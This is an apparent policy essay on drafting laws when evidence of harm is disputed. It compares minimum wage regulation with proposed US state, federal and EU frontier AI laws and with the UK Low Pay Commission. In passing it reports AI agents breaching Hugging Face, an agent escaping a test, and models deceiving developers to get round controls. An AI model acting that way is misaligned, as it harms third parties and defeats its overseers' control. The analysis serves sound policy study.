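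The usual examples are also a biased sample. Tobacco and climate change are famous because the doubters turned out to be wrong. A fair sample would include warnings about harms that mostly didn't occur, such as some of those about genetically modified crops. Without those cases, the history can't show how often a call for more evidence is a delaying tactic.

The analogy, if used carelessly, lets people dismiss an argument without answering it. Casper and colleagues place Narayanan and Kapoor among the advocates of evidence-based policy, but warn against taking a one-dimensional view of that group. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no reference class supports extinction forecasts, and whether they are right doesn't depend on who else finds the objection convenient.

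Besides asking a doubter what result would change his mind, legislators can test his good faith by asking whether he supports a law to gather the evidence. They can also compare a company's public statements with its internal documents, if the law gives somebody access, a test that tobacco executives would have failed. People who raise alarms should also have to name a result that would reassure them. Data from a neutral source can make motives matter less, as the government's payroll counts did in the New Jersey fast-food dispute.

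### What the events of 2026 added

By 2026 it was harder to claim there was no evidence. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international report, said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that some concerns "were only theoretical until this year". He cited early signs of deception in frontier models and an attack in late 2025 in which hackers, allegedly backed by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's programming tool.

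That summer, AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the founder of xAI agreed. President Trump dismissed the calls and described the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world as a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that legislation couldn't be rushed.

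The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that AI agents can break into a company's systems, but weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose everyone agreed that such an incident was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't. Each person should then double their earlier odds of catastrophe. A sceptic would go from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent and a worried expert from 25 to 40 per cent, so their estimates would still differ by a factor of 200.

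One incident also isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, because the public doesn't know how many agents ran without doing anything similar. The incident has no direct bearing on biological weapons or on whether people could regain control of a system after losing it.

The executives' warnings are harder to interpret. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. They may have seen something alarming, or they may want their rivals to slow down or expect the rules to hurt smaller companies more. Their agreement does undermine the comparison with tobacco, whose executives denied the danger, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. The most useful response would be to ask them for the data behind their concern.

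### How courts treat disputed science

Courts demand much less evidence from a legislature than from an agency. In *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), the US Supreme Court upheld Washington State's minimum wage for women. It said the legislature was entitled to its judgement even if the policy's wisdom was "debatable and its effects uncertain". Lawmakers therefore rarely have to prove anything about jobs or AI risk to defend an ordinary economic law in court.

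Laws that compel speech need supporting evidence that ordinary economic laws do not, which matters for AI because many proposals require disclosure. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against notices that California required of pregnancy centres, saying that a disclosure duty must address a harm that is "potentially real not purely hypothetical". A legislature that requires safety reports should therefore put its evidence on record.

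An agency has to justify the rules it writes under a statute. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, and OSHA reasoned that since nobody had identified a safe level, it should set the lowest feasible limit. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in 1980, in a case usually called *Benzene*. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the five justices in the majority, held that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk.

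Stevens gave the example of a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, which clearly would not be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider that significant. He added that OSHA didn't need scientific certainty. It could use cautious assumptions and risk protecting workers too much, as long as reputable scientists supported those assumptions.

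The sceptics' 0.1 per cent for human extinction from AI happens to be one in a thousand. An agency couldn't simply quote it, however, because a court would ask what supported the figure, and the agency would have only the opinions of 11 people to offer. Justice Marshall, dissenting in *Benzene*, objected that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. The demand for better evidence delayed the limit of 1 part per million by nine years, until OSHA reinstated it in 1987 with estimates of the deaths it would prevent.

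Three years after *Benzene*, the Supreme Court was far more lenient. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed, when licensing reactors, that permanently buried waste would release no radiation. The Court unanimously upheld the assumption in *Baltimore Gas* (1983). It said that judges must generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". The commission had disclosed the uncertainty and had used cautious assumptions elsewhere to offset it.

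An agency could rely on the deference in *Baltimore Gas* to dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe as easily as to take it seriously. Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero, and *Baltimore Gas* fits that description. But an agency that dismissed the risk would have to give a reason. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not refuse to regulate greenhouse gases merely by pointing to remaining uncertainty. It would have to explain that the uncertainty was too profound for a reasoned judgement.

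Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what the words mean. Suppose a statute lets an agency restrict models that pose a "serious risk". Courts would still defer to the agency on whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because that is a question of fact. But whether a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as "serious" may be a question of law, and a judge could overrule the agency on it. The Court also said that a legislature may expressly give an agency the power to define a term, or give it discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

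European judges have gone further in accepting precaution. In 1998 the Council of the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers used to make animals grow faster, because bacteria might become resistant and infect people. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. The manufacturer sued, and in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) the Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that public authorities may act before the reality and seriousness of a risk become fully apparent.

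The court also held that a ban can't rest on a purely hypothetical risk, and that the authorities must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. They may reject their experts' conclusion, but only with reasons of comparable scientific quality. A forecast of AI catastrophe that doesn't explain how it would happen would probably not meet these requirements, but a specific danger supported by laboratory results could, even if reputable scientists disputed those results.

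### Writing the standard into the law

A few words in a statute can decide which of these tests an agency faces:

| Wording | Where it appears | What the agency has to show |
|---|---|---|
| "will endanger" | US Clean Air Act on fuel additives, before 1977 | A significant risk of harm, though it took a divided appeals court to establish that proof of actual harm was unnecessary |
| "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" | The same act since 1977 | Reasonable grounds to expect danger |
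| "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safety | Occupational Safety and Health Act, as read in *Benzene* | That a significant risk is more likely than not |
| "imminent catastrophic risk" | The proposed federal Frontier Act | Probably that a catastrophe is close as well as possible; no court has interpreted it |

The first two rows come from a dispute over lead in petrol. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the appeals court in Washington allowed the EPA to act before anyone had proved that lead from exhaust fumes was harming people. Congress then amended the statute so that agencies wouldn't have to win the same argument again.

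The word "imminent" in the last row could cause trouble. WLRN reports that the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented the risk described there. An official with strong evidence that a model could help to cause a catastrophe, but no idea when, might lose in court for failing to show that the risk was imminent. The drafters may intend this, since a suspension is a drastic step. If they don't, they should define "imminent" by how soon the government must act to prevent the harm, not by how soon the harm will occur.

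A legislature that wants an agency's judgement to survive review should also say what counts as evidence. Otherwise a company can argue that only recorded injuries count. A clause might read: "The agency may rely on the best available evidence, including test results, modelling, incident reports and expert judgement, and need not find that harm has already occurred." The statute should also explicitly let the agency define technical terms such as "dangerous capability". If legislators want the agency to have the power to halt a company's work, the statute should say so explicitly, because since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation for powers of vast economic and political significance.

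In return, the agency should have to publish its reasoning, including its assumptions, the strongest contrary evidence and its reasons for overruling any scientific advisers. The commission in *Baltimore Gas* won partly because it had been open about what it didn't know.

Finally, the law should specify which side loses when evidence is missing, and this can vary with the power the agency is using. An agency could be allowed to demand test results whenever it has reasonable grounds to suspect a danger, but be required to show a serious risk by substantial evidence before suspending a model. If the developer withholds the results, the burden could shift to the developer to show that the model is safe enough to stay in use.

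## Drafting a law that does not depend on the disputed number

Legislators who can't agree on how likely a harm is may still agree on a duty that makes sense either way. Before choosing how to draft one, they can ask what someone must know to apply it, how it might fail, and what burden it would impose if the feared harm, such as large job losses from a wage floor or a catastrophe caused by frontier AI, never happens.

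### Duties to disclose

An information-forcing duty makes the party holding the evidence produce or disclose it. Drafters can write one without knowing what the evidence shows, as long as they know who holds it. Most American states make employers report their workers' pay but not their hours, which is one reason economists still argue about whether minimum wages cut hours. Washington State collects both, and researchers used its records to study Seattle's minimum wage increase.

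California's SB 53 applies the same idea to AI. Any developer of a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train must publish a transparency report before releasing the model. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. About every three months, they must send the state's emergency services office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

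If the pessimists are wrong, these duties take up some staff time and perhaps expose some commercial secrets. Disclosure without standards may also change very little. SB 53 lets developers choose the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, so a developer that sets a high threshold can comply fully without changing what it does. The duty to report "any assessment" also reveals little if the developer does few assessments, though the developer must at least do what its own framework describes.

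Some drafters would have the government gather evidence itself. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Rep. Whitesides's office has promoted, would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. People can want to know how close such systems are without believing they are dangerous.

### Proxy thresholds

A proxy threshold uses something measurable to decide who a law covers when the risk itself is hard to measure. California's $20 fast-food wage applies to chains with at least 60 restaurants nationwide, on the assumption that big chains can better afford it. AI laws usually use training compute, revenue and spending as proxies. Drafters need some evidence that the proxy rises with the danger, and Governor Newsom found that evidence missing when he vetoed SB 1047.

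A threshold limits the burden of a false alarm because it exempts everyone below it. But a fixed threshold can become outdated. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 in two years and 5 × 10^25 in three. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would cover that model today but miss an equally capable one trained three years from now.

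The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make a threshold that is too high harder to correct. The official in charge must review the thresholds at least every two years and take account of more efficient algorithms, but may only raise the thresholds. Raising the threshold makes sense if harmless models come to exceed 10^26 operations. If a dangerous model can be trained with fewer, Congress would have to pass another law to lower it.

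The EU AI Act handles the problem better. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold without new legislation. All of these adjustments require someone to judge the danger, so a proxy that can be corrected depends more on expert opinion than a fixed one.

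A threshold set in dollars can also become outdated. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. If computing prices halved, a system that had cost $150 million to train would cost $75 million and no longer be covered, even though it would be just as capable.

The bill's other threshold is odder. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that the bill covers an operator only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. On that wording, the law might not cover a new model in its first year on the market, when people know least about it.

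### Phase-ins, triggers and California's pause clause

California's 2016 minimum wage law combined a phase-in with a trigger, a condition written in advance that starts or stops a duty. For employers with at least 26 workers, the minimum rose from $10 to $15 an hour in six steps between January 2017 and January 2022. Each step took effect a year later for smaller employers.

Every July the state's finance director had to check the economy and the budget. The governor could postpone the next minimum wage increase by a year if jobs across the state had fallen over the previous three or six months and sales tax receipts had fallen over the year. He could also postpone an increase if the state expected a budget deficit larger than 1 per cent of its revenue, but only twice for that reason. The finance director needed payroll counts, tax receipts and a budget forecast, but no estimate of how minimum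 wages affect employment.

In 2020 the pandemic closed much of the economy, and Newsom could have held the minimum at $13. He let it rise to $14 in January 2021. The law specified in advance when the governor could pause an increase, but left the decision to him. It also said that annual inflation adjustments would start early if inflation went above 7 per cent. That happened in 2022, and the minimum rose automatically to $15.50 the following January.

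If the pessimists are wrong about jobs, an unnecessary pause costs a full-time worker who was due a raise of $1 an hour about $2,000 over the year. The more serious weakness is that the clause measured the state's economy rather than the effect of the law, so a pandemic could trigger it. Job losses caused by the minimum wage probably could not. The first estimate by Clemens and colleagues was a loss of 18,000 fast-food jobs, which is 0.1 per cent of California's roughly 18 million jobs and too few to stand out in a statewide count.

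Drafters could have tied the trigger to a comparison of fast-food jobs in California and other states. That would come closer to measuring the law's effect, but someone would have to choose the other states. Economists have argued over that choice since the New Jersey study, and a pay rise would now depend on it. A simple trigger avoids the dispute but measures something other than the law's effect.

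For AI, a trigger that takes effect only after a measurable catastrophe is useless, so drafters look for earlier signs, such as a security breach or a test result. Because the developer often controls whether anyone sees those signs, the law also needs to require their disclosure.

Legislators need to know even less to design a phase-in than to design a trigger. Steps of 50 cents or $1 stay close to increases that economists have already studied, and legislators can stop if the results are bad, but workers have to wait for the full raise. AI laws usually phase in the safeguards, so a slow start works against the pessimists. If a catastrophe is likely within two years, an 18-month delay loses most of the protection.

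### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires somebody to re-examine the law but leaves it in force. To write either, legislators only have to guess when better evidence will be available.

A sunset clause limits the harm if the pessimists are wrong, because an unnecessary restriction expires automatically. It fails if the restriction turns out to be necessary and a divided legislature can't agree to renew it. Deadlock therefore helps the restriction's opponents under a sunset clause and its supporters under a review clause, which leaves the law in force unless the legislature changes it.

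The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, made unusual use of a sunset by applying it to a limit on regulation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have barred states from regulating how developers build AI models, but that the ban would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. Deadlock in Congress would therefore have returned that power to the states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

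California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The department can't change the definitions itself, so an outdated threshold stays in force until the legislature acts.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill at the other extreme, which would permanently ban companies from developing "superintelligence", according to WLRN. Any later Congress could repeal the ban, but opponents would need a majority. A legislator who thinks catastrophe unlikely has much more reason to oppose that bill than a ban that expires in three years.

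### Different rules in different places

Oregon sets three minimum wages, with the highest in the Portland area and the lowest in rural counties, because a single minimum would have a larger bite (its ratio to the median wage) where wages are lower. If the median is $30 an hour in a city and $20 in the countryside, a $15 minimum has a bite of 50 per cent in the city and 75 per cent in the countryside. Legislators who want the same bite everywhere need only local wage data. If the pessimists are wrong, rural workers receive less than they could have had. The rule can also fail at the boundary, because workers and employers can cross it.

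Regional variation in the minimum wage also lets economists compare places with different laws. This is much harder with AI laws, because a company that changes how it builds a model to satisfy California will usually sell the same model in Texas, so Texas is affected too. States can still learn about administration. If New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California allows 15 days, officials can compare the number and quality of the reports.

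Companies object that differing state rules are expensive, but that cost is also disputed. The tech trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, from a year in which states enacted 131, so it is poor evidence about the cost of a frontier law that applies to a handful of companies.

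A lawmaker can also lose the chance to experiment. Fiefia's Utah bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Emergency powers

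A legislature can leave the hardest decision to an official, who may halt a model if a danger appears. Legislators then don't have to estimate the risk when they vote, but the official has to estimate it later, possibly within days and with poor evidence.

If the pessimists are wrong, the power does almost no harm until someone uses it. A mistaken order could take away a product that millions of people rely on. Officials might also use the power to punish a company they dislike or to help its rival. Or they might hesitate until it's too late, perhaps because halting a popular product would be embarrassing if the danger proved imaginary.

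The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed safeguards against abuse of the power to suspend a model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order from the commerce secretary under section 8 would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it with a new finding.

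Each order would have to state what the developer must do to have it lifted, and Congress would receive a copy. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost a developer $10 million a day for each violation, or $450 million over 45 days for a single violation.

These deadlines stop an official from turning a weak suspicion into an indefinite ban, but they do less to prevent a bad first order. A company that loses 45 days at the launch of a new model may lose customers permanently, even if the secretary later withdraws the order.

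### Liability and insurance

Under a liability rule, a developer pays for harm after it happens. Courts assess the actual damage and its cause, so legislators don't need to predict either. If the pessimists are wrong, there are few claims and the rule costs little. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed such a rule in the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

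Liability works badly for the largest harms because a developer can lose no more than it is worth, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it has too little reason to spend money on safety.

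A legislature can require developers to carry insurance, so that money is available to pay claims and insurers have a reason to check the risk in advance. The premium still depends on the disputed number. For $1 billion of cover, an insurer who puts the yearly chance of a full claim at 0.1 per cent needs to charge at least $1 million a year, while one who puts it at 3 per cent needs to charge at least $30 million. Insurers may also refuse to cover the risk at all, in which case the requirement would amount to a ban.

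Whether liability has any effect depends on the details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that lists liability for severe harms as a single principle, and says that turning that principle into a workable standard is the hardest part. California may provide some answers first. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the attacks on Hugging Face.

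### State and European laws

The laws of California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on disclosure and proxy thresholds. New York's RAISE Act shows how much a probability standard can matter in negotiations. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", so officials would have had to decide how much risk was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53. The amended law sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and creates an office to oversee developers.

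The 2025 bill also defined harm narrowly, requiring it to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, as Future of Privacy Forum notes in comparing the bill with SB 53. Neither a sceptic who gives a catastrophe one chance in a thousand nor an expert who gives it one chance in four would call it probable. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) refers instead to a "foreseeable and material risk", which can include unlikely events.

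Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. An auditor doesn't need an opinion about the chance of catastrophe to check whether a company followed its own framework. That makes audits a natural choice for a divided legislature, but even a careful audit of a weak framework can show only whether the company followed it.

The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so these developers must estimate likelihood to some extent, though they needn't publish a single figure. The Commission can also require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

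California may soon go further too. Newsom has recommended emergency shutdown orders, continuing oversight by independent evaluators, and a power to cap the computing a company uses for AI research done by AI. Wiblin, who supports the plan, notes that none of it is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. The computing would be easy to measure, but the level of the cap would be much harder to choose, because a low cap could delay useful research and a high one might not slow anything.

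### The federal proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. In the July text, its duties grow with the size of the developer:

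- Any developer above 10^26 operations would publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual audit of its compliance.
- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

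A laboratory that spent $5 billion but sold nothing would be in the lowest group, because both higher groups require revenue. Drafters could close that gap by letting spending alone qualify a laboratory for a higher group.

The bill would improve on simple disclosure by giving the regulator the full version of what developers publish, including any secrets they could remove from the public version. Developers would also face penalties for knowingly making false statements in their transparency reports.

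The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties of the same kind. The June draft contained a similar ban. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good. Trahan's November revision would preserve state laws that are more protective. Obernolte hasn't formally joined the revised bill.

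Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A licensing requirement like this can shift the burden of proof to the developer. But if the pessimists are wrong, the public loses the benefits of every model the regulator delays. The regulator also needs enough staff to keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology says of a similar proposal that a check before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out.

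The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, or require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

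Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE the strongest of the three, but they consider time its biggest problem. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months.

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act is much narrower. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Keeping a working switch makes sense at almost any probability of disaster. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee supports the idea.

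Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but Broadband Breakfast's account suggests that it wouldn't have covered the breach. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's agent escaped during a test and used a model the company hadn't released. The FRONTIER Act's list of incidents includes "loss of control" with no exception for testing, so that act probably would have covered the breach.

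Another bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's American AI Security Act, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a new model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This would protect developers from delays at an overworked agency, but it would also allow the release of a model too complicated to assess in 60 days.

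Whether any of these bills will pass is unclear. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in several areas. But President Trump can veto a bill, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

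### Licensing without a licensing law

The federal government already has some control over releases. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

Events that month made the arrangement look less voluntary. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. The Commerce Department lifted them at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider.

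In October 2026 a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as licensing in practice. A developer that has seen the government pull a rival's product has good reason to treat a request as an order. The same applies to auditing. In September the heads of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that included outside safety audits, and the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire an auditor.

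This informal system let officials act without waiting for Congress, which matters if the danger is urgent. But outsiders can't tell what standard the officials apply. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of July the White House had shared draft testing standards with the companies but not with the public. A company can't easily challenge a decision if it doesn't know the test, and the public can't see whether officials treated two companies alike.

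The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would end some of this improvisation, but an official could still use export controls as before by giving a different reason, such as keeping the technology from a foreign government.

### Who has to judge the danger

| Law or proposal | Who is covered | What sets off a duty | Who judges the danger | Must anyone estimate a probability? |
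|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | A new model, an incident or a reporting date | The developer | No figure, but it must identify "foreseeable and material" risks |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publication duties or an incident | The developer, overseen by a state office | Much as in California |
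| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Publication duties, an incident or an audit | The developer, with an outside auditor | Not to check compliance with a framework |
| EU AI Act | Models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Crossing the threshold, designation or an incident | The developer, then the Commission | In part, since risk includes probability |
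| FRONTIER Act | Three groups above 10^26 operations | A new model, an incident, an audit date or an emergency | The developer, a verifier and the commerce secretary | Yes, for "acceptable" mitigation and probably for emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | A planned release | Verifiers and a new regulator | In effect, to approve or refuse |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers of advanced models | Internal use, a release or an emergency | Government evaluators and the commerce secretary | In effect, to set standards or block a model |
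| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems above $100 million in training cost and $500 million in earnings | Coverage or an incident | The Department of Homeland Security | Not to keep a switch; in effect, to order its use |
| Federal practice since June 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | A planned release | The administration | Unclear, because the standards aren't public |

A legislature can most easily agree on duties that can be met without estimating the size of the risk. But if a law lets someone stop a model, that person has to decide how much danger is too much.

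### Where the number comes back

Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers assess whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The July text uses the expected value rule to define this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The model is acceptable if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.5 per cent. A verifier who puts it at 0.38 per cent expects a loss of $38 billion and approves the safeguards. Another who puts it at 3 per cent expects a loss of $300 billion and finds the same safeguards inadequate. Since developers choose among licensed verifiers, they have a reason to pick one with a low estimate of the risk.

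The definition also sets no upper limit on risk. If the benefits were $1,000 billion, a 9 per cent chance of the same catastrophe would be acceptable, because the expected loss would be $900 billion. Congress may not want to permit that. It could add a maximum probability, but then members would have to agree on the number.

The power to suspend a model has a different problem, which is that the bill leaves unclear how close the harm must be. The July text defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of harm above the bill's thresholds. Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists today even if the harm is years away, so the secretary could suspend any model that posed a material risk of such harm. A court might instead hold that "imminent" must add something, and require evidence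 that the harm is close.

Neither reading specifies how probable the harm has to be. A sceptical secretary could decline to act on the same evidence that leads a worried one to suspend a model. Congress would have avoided the argument over the number by leaving it to one official, who might have to settle it within hours.

The condition would be better if it depended on an event that investigators can establish without a theory of AI catastrophe. One example from the bill's own list of critical safety incidents is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". People can investigate whether the deception happened, but the quoted phrase brings back the dispute about probability.

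Drafters could let the secretary issue a short provisional order after any of several observable events: someone steals a model's weights, a model escapes its developer's control, or a developer refuses to hand over test results. Only a longer order would require a finding about the size of the risk, and by then the government would have had 45 days to collect evidence. The list could omit a danger that nobody foresaw, so the statute would also need a general power to respond to unlisted dangers. That power could have a higher standard of proof and an earlier expiry date.

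## Revising the rule as results come in

A law can fix the date of a review or the condition for a pause, but someone still has to read the results and change the rule. Britain gives much of that work on the minimum wage to the Low Pay Commission, which has advised the government since before the first national minimum took effect in 1999. Seattle had no such body when it raised its minimum wage in 2015, and two university teams that evaluated the law gave the city opposite findings within a week of each other.

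### The commission's year

Of the Low Pay Commission's nine members, three come from the employers' side, three come from the workers' side, and three, including the chair, are independent. The government begins each round by setting a remit for what the minimum wage should achieve. The members then invite written evidence, visit employers and workers, and pay for outside research, such as a Frontier Economics project on how the minimum wage affects prices. For the 2026 rates, they received 95 written responses and met more than 100 businesses, unions and other bodies, according to the commission's annual report.

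In October the commissioners agree on rates and recommend them to ministers, who make the final decision. The new rates start the following April, and the commission then studies their effects and begins again. The Low Pay Commission's *LPC advice to Government on 2026 minimum wage rates* (2025) called its figures "the agreed view of the whole Commission". Such agreement helps because employers' groups and unions find it harder to attack a rate that their own side helped to set.

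The latest round ended on 28 October 2026, when the government accepted the recommendations in full. From April 2027 the minimum will be £13.21 an hour for workers aged 21 and over and £11.27 for those aged 18 to 20, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Plans Minimum Wage Increases But with Smaller Rises* (2026). Workers aged 16 and 17 and most apprentices will get at least £8.31. All these rates will rise by 3.9 per cent.

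### From caution to targets

For its first 16 years the commission had no numerical target. Its remit in 2014 was to help as many low-paid workers as possible without damaging their employment prospects. In 2015 the government introduced a higher adult rate, the National Living Wage, and set a target for it as a share of the median wage. A second target followed in 2020.

| Year | Bite of the adult rate | The government's instruction |
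|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 45.6% | Raise pay without harming jobs |
| 2015 | 52.5% | The same |
| 2020 | 60%, for workers aged 25 and over | Reach 60% by 2020 |
| 2025 | About two-thirds, for workers aged 21 and over | Reach two-thirds by 2024, then don't fall below it |
| 2027 | About 65.5%, if pay forecasts are right | Treat two-thirds as a reference point |

The last figure follows from the commission's estimate that the minimum wage would have to be £13.44 to reach two-thirds of median pay by October 2027, since £13.21 is 98.3 per cent of £13.44.

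When the government set the first target, it also accepted more risk. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, expected the policy to result in about 60,000 fewer jobs by 2020. Because the OBR also expected almost a million new jobs overall, the Chancellor, George Osborne, went ahead without requiring economists to agree that the harm would be zero.

### What happened to jobs

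Between 2016 and 2025, the weekly pay of workers on the National Living Wage rose by 20 per cent after inflation, while the median for other jobs rose by 4 per cent. The best estimate of the effect on jobs comes from an Institute for Fiscal Studies study of the years 2015 to 2019, which found an own-wage elasticity of −0.17, not statistically different from zero. The commission's own analysis of the same period found a slight gain in jobs. Klement's *The UK's experience with the National Living Wage* describes a study by Pinjas Albagli and colleagues that also found a small rise in full-time employment in low-paying industries after the 2016 increase.

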